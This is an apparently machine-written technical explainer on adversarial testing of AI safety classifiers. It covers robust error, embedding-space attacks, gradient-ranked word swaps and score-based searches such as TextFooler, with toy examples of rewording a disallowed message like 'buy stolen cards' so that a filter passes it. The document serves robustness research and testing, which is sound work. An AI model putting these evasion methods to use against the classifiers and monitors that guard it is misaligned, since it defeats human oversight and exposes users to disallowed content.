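# Testing Safety Classifiers Against Worst-Case Text Across Different Domains

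## What a safety classifier does and what a worst-case test asks of it

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and labels it as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. Researchers also call it a guardrail model or guard model. Social media platforms use these models to check users' posts, and chatbot companies use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. One classifier often has to work in several domains, meaning settings with their own kind of text and rules, such as a discussion forum, a bank's help desk or a tool that writes code.

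Developers usually measure a classifier on a fixed collection of labelled texts and report how often it is right. That figure is a poor guide to how the classifier performs against people trying to evade it, who can reword, misspell or pad a disallowed message and try again. In a worst-case test, the tester specifies which altered versions of a text such an attacker may use, then looks for the version on which the classifier does worst.

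### From a message to a decision

Suppose a forum forbids requests for other people's login details, and a user posts "send me your password". The classifier first splits the message into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Here the tokens might be *send*, *me*, *your*, *pass* and *word*. Each token has a numbered place in the classifier's vocabulary, where the classifier stores a list of numbers called the token's embedding.

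The embeddings then go through an encoder, a stack of layers that adjusts each token's numbers based on the tokens around it. For example, *pass* gets different numbers before *word* than after *mountain*. The model uses the adjusted numbers to form one list for the whole message. This list has hundreds or thousands of numbers in a real model, but in a toy model with only two, it might be (1.2, −0.4). The list is called a shared representation when the model uses it for several decisions.

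A head is a small final layer that turns the shared representation into a score for one category. The simplest head multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A fraud head with weights 2 and 1 and constant −1 computes 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) − 1 = 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73. A harassment head with weights −1 and 2 and no constant computes −1 × 1.2 + 2 × (−0.4) = −2.0 from the same two numbers, which gives a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, only the fraud head flags the message.

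If the threshold is raised to 0.8, the message passes both heads, although the model itself hasn't changed. The operator chooses the threshold based on how much over-flagging they will tolerate. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a study of six open guard models, uses 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, bases its thresholds on the effect on users, setting them so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

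### Where the classifier sits in a product

The toy model is an encoder with several heads. The OpenAI moderation model described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the same design, with eight heads on one network. Such a model runs separately from any chatbot it guards. The developer usually fixes its categories during training, which *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) names as the main limitation of the early moderation services. *GLiGuard* (2026) reduces this limitation by giving the encoder a description of each category along with the text, and claims results competitive with guard models 23 to 90 times larger.

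Most of those larger models are language models fine-tuned to output a verdict, which is the dominant form in the current generation according to *Opir* (2026). Llama Guard, an early example, is a general language model of 7 billion parameters that Meta trained further on labelled safety data. It takes in a policy and a text and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". Models like this still turn tokens into a score. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. However, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) cautions that many guards of this kind produce uncalibrated scores, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that the verdict is right nine times in ten.

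A probe is a small classifier that reads the chatbot's own activations, the numbers its layers produce for every token it processes, so it doesn't need a second model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on a layer from the middle of the network. The simplest version scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations and averages the scores over the message. In a long message, averaging can hide a short harmful passage. If ten tokens in a thousand score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94 and the message looks harmless. To fix this, they used the highest-scoring position instead of the average. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes did about as well as a separate Gemini model prompted to judge the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has put probes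 into the public version of Gemini.

The position of the classifier limits what it can stop. A standalone filter can reject a message before the chatbot processes it, and it can guard a chatbot whose internals are secret. As *COGNIT-Guard* points out, a probe can do neither, because it depends on a particular model's activations. But a standalone filter requires an extra model call on every message, which *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) aims to avoid by using probes. Either form can read the chatbot's answer as well as the user's request. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built checks the answer in batches while the chatbot is still writing it. It reads the request too, because an answer in agreed code words can look innocent on its own.

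### Ordinary error and robust error

Write x for a text, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Let the loss ℓ be 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. Ordinary error is the expected loss over texts as they turn up:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Robust error puts a maximum inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

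The perturbation set S(x) contains x and every altered version of x that the tester allows the attacker to use. The worst-case perturbation is the member of S(x) with the highest loss. When the loss is either 0 or 1, x counts as a failure if the classifier gets even one member of S(x) wrong.

For example, a classifier might be tested on ten messages, each with twenty permitted versions. It gets every version of one message wrong. For four others, it gets the original right but one of the twenty versions wrong. Its ordinary error, measured on the original messages, is 10%, and it gets 12% of all 200 versions wrong. Its robust error is 50%, because for five of the ten messages an attacker has at least one version that the classifier gets wrong.

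This gap between averaging and maximising helps explain why measurements of the same weakness disagree. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers, and counted an answer as unstable if at least one paraphrase changed the guard model's verdict. Across six guard models, between 36% and 75% of the answers confidently rated unsafe were unstable, compared with fewer than 1% of those confidently rated safe. (The unsafe group was probably small, judging by how many of its percentages are round numbers.) *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which tested guards for AI systems that carry out tasks, pooled the flips over all paraphrases and subtracted those that occurred under a placebo condition, which left at most 1.4 percentage points for any guard. The two results need not conflict, because the models and texts differ and part of the difference comes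 from how the flips were counted. If each paraphrase had a 1.4% chance of flipping the verdict, independently of the others, about 19% of texts would have at least one flip among fifteen paraphrases. The figure would be lower if the flips clustered on the same few texts.

The label y in the formula also matters. Pinneri and Louizos define robustness as giving every paraphrase the same verdict as the original, whether or not that verdict was correct, so a classifier that labels everything safe is perfectly robust by their definition. They saw a mild form of this problem when they trained guard models towards the average score of each paraphrase set. Verdicts flipped less often, but scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell.

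### Which altered texts may count

The maximum measures the classifier's mistakes only if every text in S(x) keeps the label y. If an alteration turns a disallowed text into an allowed one, the test records a failure when the classifier correctly allows it.

With images, testers can preserve the label fairly easily by letting S(x) be every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. To a person, all of these look like the same picture. Text has no comparable measure of distance. Changing one letter turns "the transfer is now authorised" into "the transfer is not authorised", while two sentences with no words in common can express the same threat.

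In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured how often automatic attacks change a text's correct label. They collected 1.5 million texts that twelve attack methods had altered to fool a classifier, and had five crowdworkers judge each of 5,581 of them. About 81% of the altered abusive comments kept their label, compared with only about half of the reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", so the classifier's new verdict of positive was correct. Ordinary disagreement among raters may explain some of the loss, but the loss is too large to ignore. Abusive comments probably kept their label more often because an insult usually remains an insult when the words around it change.

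Alterations made by people can also change a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people edited texts by hand to change a classifier's output, and other people judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers gave machine-altered texts an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4 for preserving meaning. Such ratings depend on how the question is worded. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that judges asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes because few words differ. It proposes asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning, and requiring an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

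Human judges are slow, so testers often use a language model to filter out paraphrases that change the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos did this, and on a standard set of sentence pairs, over 90% of the pairs their model judged equivalent were equivalent. But a worst-case test takes the maximum over a set of paraphrases, so a single one that changed the meaning is enough to register a failure. If each of fifteen paraphrases had a 10% chance of having changed the meaning, about four sets in five would contain at least one that did. Some of the flips they found could therefore be correct verdicts on texts that no longer meant the same thing. A tester can shrink S(x) to reduce this risk, but real attackers will not limit themselves to the texts in it.

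The label also depends on which rules apply. "Amateurish" and "enthusiastic" are opposites to a sentiment classifier, but both are harmless under a fraud policy. "I will kill you" counts as violent content under Markov and colleagues' policy, though they concede that it may be acceptable in fiction. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *POLY-GUARD* that even a shared category name such as "privacy violation" means different things on social media and in a personnel department. A perturbation set that is valid in one domain may therefore be invalid in another.

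### Several domains

Each domain therefore needs its own stock of texts, its own labels and its own perturbation sets, and has its own robust error. Call it R₁ for the first domain, R₂ for the second, and so on. There are two natural ways to reduce these to one number. Average-domain risk is their mean, which the tester may weight by each domain's share of traffic. Worst-domain risk is the largest of them. Here are two classifiers on an invented forum and an invented bank:

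| | Robust error, forum | Robust error, bank | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Classifier B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Classifier A does better on average, but B does better on the worst domain. If nine in ten messages come from the forum, A's weighted average drops to 13% and its lead looks decisive, but an attacker who targets the bank still succeeds against A on 40% of texts.

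*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) gives a reason to care about the maximum even without an attacker, because the mix of traffic across groups may shift. Expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so if any mix is possible, the highest expected loss occurs when all traffic comes from the worst group. Worst-domain risk is therefore an upper bound on expected loss for any mix of these groups. It treats failures on the forum and at the bank as equally serious, which an operator may well dispute.

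### What the attacker knows and wants

A classifier's robust error is a fixed quantity, but testers usually can't try every member of S(x), and how close their search comes to the maximum depends on what they can see of the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit texts and see a score or only the final decision. Gray-box attacks fall between these. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama Guard and inspect every weight, but someone testing a probe inside a commercial chatbot may see only whether the chatbot refused. White-box assumptions favor the attacker, and NIST says they are used to test a system against the worst case. A black-box search that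 finds no errors may have missed some that a stronger search would find.

Attackers can also try to get harmless content flagged. Usually they want a disallowed text to pass, so Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, but they noted that someone might get another user banned by tricking that user into posting text that sets off an abuse filter. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows that attacks of this second kind work on guardrails that read images, where slight alterations got most of the harmless pictures flagged.

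Missed disallowed texts and wrongly flagged allowed texts should be counted separately because disallowed texts are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be useless but have an ordinary error of just 0.04% in that category. Kramár and colleagues track the false positive rate, the share of allowed texts flagged, separately from the share of disallowed texts missed. When choosing a threshold, they give the most weight to flags on ordinary, unrelated traffic.

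An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can use the gradient of the loss to find whether each pixel should be slightly brighter or darker to make the classifier do worse. The attacker then changes every pixel a little in its harmful direction. Text cannot be changed this gradually because tokens are separate entries in a list. A token's embedding consists of numbers, so the attacker can compute a gradient for it, but a small step may not lead to another token. For example, if the embedding of *now* is (0.2, 0.9) and that of *not* is (0.8, 0.1), a small step from *now* towards *not* might lead to (0.3, 0.8), which matches no token in the vocabulary.

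## Perturbing the embeddings instead of the words

The usual way around this problem is to allow embeddings that match no token. The tester leaves the words unchanged and adds a small vector to each of their embeddings before the encoder processes it. After looking up the embeddings, the classifier only does arithmetic on continuous numbers, so the gradient methods that work on images work here too. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) brought this idea from images to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They and later methods such as *FreeLB* (2019) used it to train classifiers, but a tester can use the same calculation to find how small a change is enough to flip a decision.

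### The worst single step

Write s for the embeddings of all the tokens in a message, laid end to end as one long list of numbers, and r for the vector added to it. The tester limits the length of r to some small number ε and looks for

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell(s + r,\, y)$$

The 0-or-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient, so testers replace it with a smooth loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

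Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network. Over a short distance, however, a smooth function is close to a straight line:

$$\ell(s + r,\, y) \approx \ell(s, y) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_s\, \ell(s, y)$$

The tester can't change ℓ(s, y), so only g · r matters. Among all vectors of length ε, the one that makes this product largest points the same way as g:

$$r = \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

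Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in ordinary training.

A toy classifier uses embeddings of two numbers each, and the policy disallows the message "buy stolen cards". The embeddings are (0.2, 0.1) for *buy*, (0.6, 0.3) for *stolen* and (0.1, 0.2) for *cards*. The classifier adds them to get (0.9, 0.6), weights the two totals by 2 and 1, adds the results and subtracts 1.95. The score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 − 1.95 = 0.45. The classifier flags any message with a positive score, so it flags this one.

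The attacker has to lower the score to make this classifier fail. The weights (2, 1) apply to each of the three embeddings, so the gradient of the score is (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1), with length √15, or about 3.87. Moving a distance ε directly against the gradient lowers the score by 3.87ε, so the decision flips at a radius of 0.45 / 3.87, or about 0.116. At ε = 0.10 the score falls to 0.06 and the classifier still flags the message. At ε = 0.15 it falls to −0.13 and the message passes, although *stolen* has only moved from (0.60, 0.30) to about (0.52, 0.26). These figures are exact because the toy score is a linear function of the embeddings.

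Random noise of the same length would do far less damage. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow point out that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient. Their film reviews averaged 239 words, and each word's embedding had 256 numbers, so an average review had about 61,000 numbers. In that many dimensions, a typical random step changes the straight-line estimate of the loss by about 0.4% as much as the worst step of the same length. A classifier that withstands random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to worst-case perturbations.

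### What ε measures

A value of ε means little until the tester says what it limits. In the toy example it limited the length of the whole perturbation. A tester could instead let every token move by ε, or let every single number change by up to ε, in which case the worst step is ε times the sign of each entry of the gradient. The same message then gives quite different results:

| What ε limits | Score at ε = 0.10 | ε at which the decision flips |
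|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole perturbation | 0.06 | 0.116 |
| Length of each token's perturbation | −0.22 | 0.067 |
| Change in each number | −0.45 | 0.050 |

If a limit of ε applies to the whole sequence and T tokens share it equally, each token moves by ε/√T. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used this kind of limit, and an ε of 5.0 worked well on their film reviews. Spread evenly over 239 words, that ε moves each word by about 0.32. Over 20 words, it moves each by about 1.1, so using one ε for long and short texts tests them differently.

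Splitting the allowance equally among tokens is also rarely the worst case. The gradient formula gives more of it to tokens that affect the loss more, and *TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) widens this difference. It multiplies each token's perturbation by that perturbation's length relative to the longest one in the text, so a perturbation half as long as the longest is halved again. It then applies the limit on the whole sequence as before. Li and Qiu also start each token's perturbation from the one they found for the same token in earlier texts, because they expect a word's sensitive directions to be similar from text to text.

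The scale of the embeddings matters as much as the kind of limit. Suppose a developer multiplies every embedding in the toy classifier by ten and divides the weights by ten. Every message gets the same score as before, but the decision now flips at a radius of 1.16 instead of 0.116. The classifier now withstands perturbations of ε = 0.15, but it is no harder to fool with real text. Training can have the same effect by making the embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed length no longer matters.

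To prevent this, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow first normalised the embeddings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts. An embedding with 256 numbers then typically has a length of about √256 = 16, so moving a word by 0.32 changes it by roughly 2% of its length. Values of ε can't be compared directly between models whose embeddings are scaled differently. Normalisation barely affected accuracy, with a test error of 7.39% against 7.33% without it.

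### Several smaller steps

In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step in the starting direction may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name comes from minimising, though the attacker climbs towards higher loss.) If the step size is α, the update is

$$r_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(r_t + \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_r\, \ell(s + r_t,\, y)$$

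The projection Π_ε shrinks any vector longer than ε to length ε, keeping its direction, and leaves all other vectors unchanged.

For example, suppose moving a single token's embedding by (a, b) raises the loss by a + b + 4b², and ε is 1. The gradient is initially (1, 1), so one step moves the embedding by (0.71, 0.71) and raises the loss by 3.41. The gradient there is about (1, 6.7), so most of the remaining gain comes from increasing b. Further steps change the move to about (0.11, 0.99), which raises the loss by 5.06. A tester who stopped after one step would underestimate the worst case by a third. On the toy classifier, extra steps gain nothing because the gradient is the same everywhere.

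Even with more steps, an attack finds the worst case only for the quantity the attacker chose to maximise. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT, a widely used encoder, with a small classifier attached for each task. The attack raised the loss more than random noise did in all four tasks. It also changed the encoder's output a great deal in sentiment analysis and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. But it changed that output no more than noise did in a commonsense reasoning task, and only slightly more in a dialogue task. In those two tasks, the attack had mostly exploited the final classifier. Wu and colleagues therefore had the attack also minimise the similarity between the encoder's outputs before and after the perturbation. In a safety classifier with several heads, an attack that maximises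 only the loss might defeat one head while barely changing the representation the others use.

### The worst case without a label

All these formulas need the correct label y, which testers often lack, because platforms have far more text than moderators can label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed using the classifier's own prediction instead. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the one that changes the predicted probabilities most:

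$$r_v = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r)\,\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

The one-step formula fails here because the divergence is at its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses the curvature instead. Near r = 0 the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst r of length ε then points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the divergence curves most steeply.

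H is too large to compute for a real network, but power iteration finds this direction without computing H. The tester starts from a random vector d of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each repetition turns d further towards the steepest direction. The tester can estimate Hd by taking a tiny step ξ along d, computing the gradient of the divergence there and dividing by ξ. In tests on images, one repetition was enough for good results, and the whole method at most tripled the computation needed for training. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied the same method to embeddings.

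On the toy classifier, the steepest direction again runs along (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1), but the curvature is the same both ways along that line, so the method may lower the score from 0.45 to 0.06 or raise it to 0.84, depending on the random start. A tester looking for missed disallowed messages would have to try both directions. Like Pinneri and Louizos's definition of robustness, the method measures stability rather than correctness, which can do harm in training. On a small set of short film reviews, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's label-free method raised the test error from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspected that training had favored stability over correctness.

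### Points that match no word

At ε = 0.15, the toy classifier fails when the embedding of *stolen* is moved to (0.52, 0.26), but no message can produce that input unless some token has exactly that embedding. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't help if that token is still *stolen*, because the message then returns to its original score of 0.45. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) found that, at the settings that worked best in training, perturbed embeddings tended to lie closer to the original word than to any other.

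Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow offered their training method only as a way to make classifiers generalise better. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the perturbed embedding doesn't match any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

A failure in embedding space may therefore correspond to no real text, and a classifier that passes the test may still fail on real text. In the toy example, *buy* and *cards* are 0.14 apart, so a perturbation of length 0.10 can't turn one into the other, and withstanding it doesn't show that the classifier would withstand a word substitution. The tester could raise ε until the ball of permitted perturbations covers every permitted substitution. A classifier that withstood the true worst perturbation in that ball would withstand all of those substitutions. However, a ball that large may also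 contain words that change the correct label. In the sentiment classifier that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained without perturbations, *bad* was the third-nearest word to *good*. The two words appear in similar sentences, so a language model gives them similar embeddings even though they have opposite meanings.

### Steering towards real words

In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) tried to make perturbations readable by allowing embeddings to move only along directions towards real words. For each word, they took the nearest neighbours, typically ten, and computed the direction to each one. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, and the gradient sets the weights. The tester can see which substitution the attack is moving towards by finding the neighbour with the largest weight.

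The restricted method produced some genuine attacks. Changing "this" to "that" in a scathing film review made the classifier label it positive. With the unrestricted method, the closest match to one perturbation was to replace the end-of-text marker with the word "Analyze", which is no use to a tester. But the restriction didn't guarantee that the correct label stayed the same. In one positive review, the attack moved "better" towards "worse", which might well make the review negative. Sato and colleagues gave examples of successful substitutions but didn't report how often they worked.

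The researchers had expected the restriction to make the method less useful for training, but on most of their datasets it didn't. With the restriction, test error fell from 6.12% to 6.08% on film reviews and from 5.94% to 5.58% on electronics reviews, but rose from 0.92% to 0.99% on encyclopedia entries. These are error rates on unaltered text, so they don't show whether the classifiers became harder to fool.

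Barham and Feizi objected that a weighted sum of directions often doesn't point towards any particular word. If one neighbour lies to the north and another to the east, equal weights move the embedding north-east. The weights can also be negative, which moves the embedding away from a neighbour. Their method picks the neighbour whose direction best matches the gradient step and moves the embedding towards only that one. It then keeps the largest quarter of the perturbations in a text and sets the rest to zero.

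Barham and Feizi compared the methods by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. The original reviews scored 117.9. Unrestricted perturbations added 4.6, Sato and colleagues' method added 5.9, and the new method added only 1.1, partly because it left three-quarters of the words unchanged. The new method's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 93.54%, nearly the same as the 93.58% for both earlier methods. Barham and Feizi also reported that their method seldom reversed the correct label, but they gave no count.

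Both methods make it easier to see which words a classifier is sensitive to. But an embedding moved only part of the way towards another word is still not that word, so an attacker can't reach it by changing the text. To find a text an attacker could send, a tester has to complete the substitution and run the classifier again.

### When the gradient gives no direction

A gradient-based attack can also fail because the gradient is uninformative, which makes a fragile classifier look robust. If every score in the toy classifier is multiplied by 1,000, the message "buy stolen cards" scores 450, and the logistic function turns that into a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient both become zero, so the one-step formula divides zero by zero and the attack stops. The decision still flips at a radius of 0.116, because the multiplication doesn't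 change the score's sign. A tester who takes the gradient of the score itself, before the logistic function is applied, finds the weak direction immediately.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same thing happens when attackers edit real text. Many such attacks try changes and keep those that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If the confidence barely moves from 100%, the attacker can't tell a useful change from a useless one.

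They took a film-review classifier and divided its raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This made it extremely confident without changing any of its decisions. They did the same in reverse to the attack. Using labelled, unaltered reviews, they found the temperature that best matched the classifier's confidence to its accuracy, and ran the attack on this calibrated copy. They then gave the altered texts to the original classifier. The table shows its accuracy against DeepWordBug, an attack that changes individual characters:

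| Classifier | Ordinary attack | Attack on calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% | not reported |
| Same classifier, made overconfident | 66% | 22% |
| Trained on embedding perturbations, with normalised gradients | 67% | 26% |

The overconfident classifier in the second row makes the same decisions as the one in the first, so its apparent gain of 46 points can't be real. The classifier in the third row became overconfident as a side effect of normalising the gradients during training, and most of its apparent gain disappeared as well. The 26% that remained is about what the same training achieved without normalised gradients, so the real improvement from training on embedding perturbations was about six points.

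Extreme underconfidence can hide weaknesses too. When Raina and colleagues pushed the classifier's confidence down to almost exactly 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose to 32%, and calibrating on unaltered reviews did not change it. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack strongest brought accuracy back down to 22%. This search takes many more queries, so a company that monitors its service would be more likely to notice it.

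Both corrections require access to the classifier's raw scores. An attacker without that access can find altered texts that fool a different model and hope they also fool the target. Raina and colleagues tried this by attacking the ordinary classifier and giving the resulting texts to an overconfident one, whose accuracy fell, but less than when they adjusted the temperature.

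## Searching for a worst-case text by edits

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) breaks 16 published attacks that edit a text's words into the same four choices. The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, which for a safety classifier is usually that a disallowed text gets labelled as allowed. The transformation is the kind of edit the attacker may make, such as swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints rule out edits that change the text too much, and the search method determines which of the remaining edits to try and in what order.

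The toy classifier gives "buy stolen cards" a score of 0.45 and flags any message with a positive score. Suppose the tester allows one substitute for each word:

| Swap | Embedding of the substitute | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| *buy* to *get* | (0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 |
| *stolen* to *taken* | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.3 |
| *cards* to *plastic* | (0.0, 0.2) | −0.2 |

Greedy search makes the single edit that lowers the score most, then repeats. Starting from "buy stolen cards", it first replaces *stolen* with *taken*, which lowers the score to 0.15, and then *cards* with *plastic*, which lowers it to −0.05. The message "buy taken plastic" passes after two edits.

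Here the tester could have tried every altered message, because there are only seven. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word text with ten substitutes per word has about 6.7 × 10²⁰. No tester can run a classifier that many times, so every practical attack tries only a tiny part of the perturbation set.

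### Ranking swaps by the gradient

A tester with white-box access can use the gradient to decide which swaps are worth trying. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for classifiers that read text one character at a time, though the method works for any kind of token. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, e_a for the embedding of the token there now, and e_b for that of a possible replacement. The estimated change in loss is

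$$\Delta \ell \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

This is the straight-line approximation from the embedding attacks, but it uses the difference between two real tokens' embeddings instead of an arbitrary small vector. The tester can compute g at every position with one forward and one backward pass, then score every possible swap with simple multiplication.

In the toy message, the score's gradient is (2, 1) at each position, and the attacker wants to lower the score. Replacing *stolen* with *taken* changes the embedding by (−0.1, −0.1), so the estimated change in the score is 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.3. The estimates for the other two swaps are −0.1 and −0.2. The attacker makes the swap with the largest estimated drop, runs the classifier to check the new score, recomputes the gradient for the altered message and repeats.

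In a real network these estimates can be badly wrong, because a swap moves the embedding some distance from the original token. Take the curved loss used earlier, which rises by a + b + 4b² when an embedding moves by (a, b). A swap that moves the embedding by (0.3, 0.1) has an estimated gain of 0.4 and a real gain of 0.44, but one that moves it by (0.5, −0.5) has an estimated gain of zero and a real gain of 1. The tester can guard against this by running the classifier on several of the top-ranked swaps, but a good swap with a low estimate may rank too low to be tested.

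Greedy search can also miss the best pair of edits, since that pair need not include the best single edit. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b most promising versions at each step instead of one. For r edits, HotFlip needs about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every possible character at every position would take b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, 10 edits, a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, HotFlip needs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with 1.4 million forward passes for trying every character.

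Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, allowing the attack to change up to 10% of the characters. Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. When they lowered that threshold to 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

### Searching with scores alone

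Many attackers can't compute a gradient, but they can learn which words matter by removing them. TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes each word in turn, records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and ranks the words by the size of the fall. It skips common words such as "the".

TextFooler works down the list from the top, looking up as many as 50 near-synonyms for each word using embeddings designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It keeps those with the same part of speech, then discards any that change the sentence too much, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. If any remaining substitutes flip the decision, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none does,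 it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

This ranking can lead to unnecessary edits. In the toy message, deleting *stolen* lowers the score by 1.5, deleting *buy* by 0.5 and deleting *cards* by 0.4, so the attack replaces the words in that order. It needs three edits, while greedy search needed two, because replacing *buy* with *get* lowers the score less than replacing *cards* with *plastic*.

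*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its substitutes from a language model instead of a list of synonyms. The attack ranks words by masking them one at a time, then uses BERT to suggest other words that fit at each position. It leaves the original word in BERT's input at this second step, because if it masked *cat* in "I like the cat", *dog* would fit equally well. The suggestions suit the context but can include antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the researchers had to filter these out with a dictionary. In a safety test, a substitute that suits the context could similarly change the meaning, turning "buy stolen cards" into "buy used cards", which is fluent but harmless.

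On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries per review. BERT-Attack cut it to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries. Averaging over both labels can hide that one is easier to attack than the other. On a set of real and fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake, but much harder to make it label fake articles as real.

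### What the search costs

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the permitted edits the same. The results below are from their tests on Yelp reviews, with a BERT classifier as the target and substitutes from the dictionary WordNet. W is the number of words, T is the number of substitutes, b is the beam width, and p is the number of altered versions that the last two methods keep in each of g rounds.

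| Search method | Queries grow with | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking words by deletion | W × T | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | b × W² × T | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic method from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) changes each version in every round and combines parts of the more successful ones. Particle swarm search also combines each version with the best ones found so far. It succeeded most often here, but used about 120 times as many queries as ranking by deletion. A success rate means little without the number of queries allowed, though how many a fair test should allow is a question of scoring.

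Ranking may matter less than its use in half of TextAttack's attacks suggests. On these reviews, Yoo and colleagues had almost the same success rate when they changed words in random order, 53.9% with 118 queries. Jin and colleagues had found a large benefit from ranking on short film reviews, where the classifier's accuracy fell to 11.5% with ranking but only to 68.3% with randomly chosen words. The results differ probably because Jin and colleagues let the random attack change only as many words as the ranked one, whereas Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the whole text. Ranking was clearly better when the substitutes came from another dictionary, HowNet, with a success rate of 91.9% compared with 72.3% for random order.

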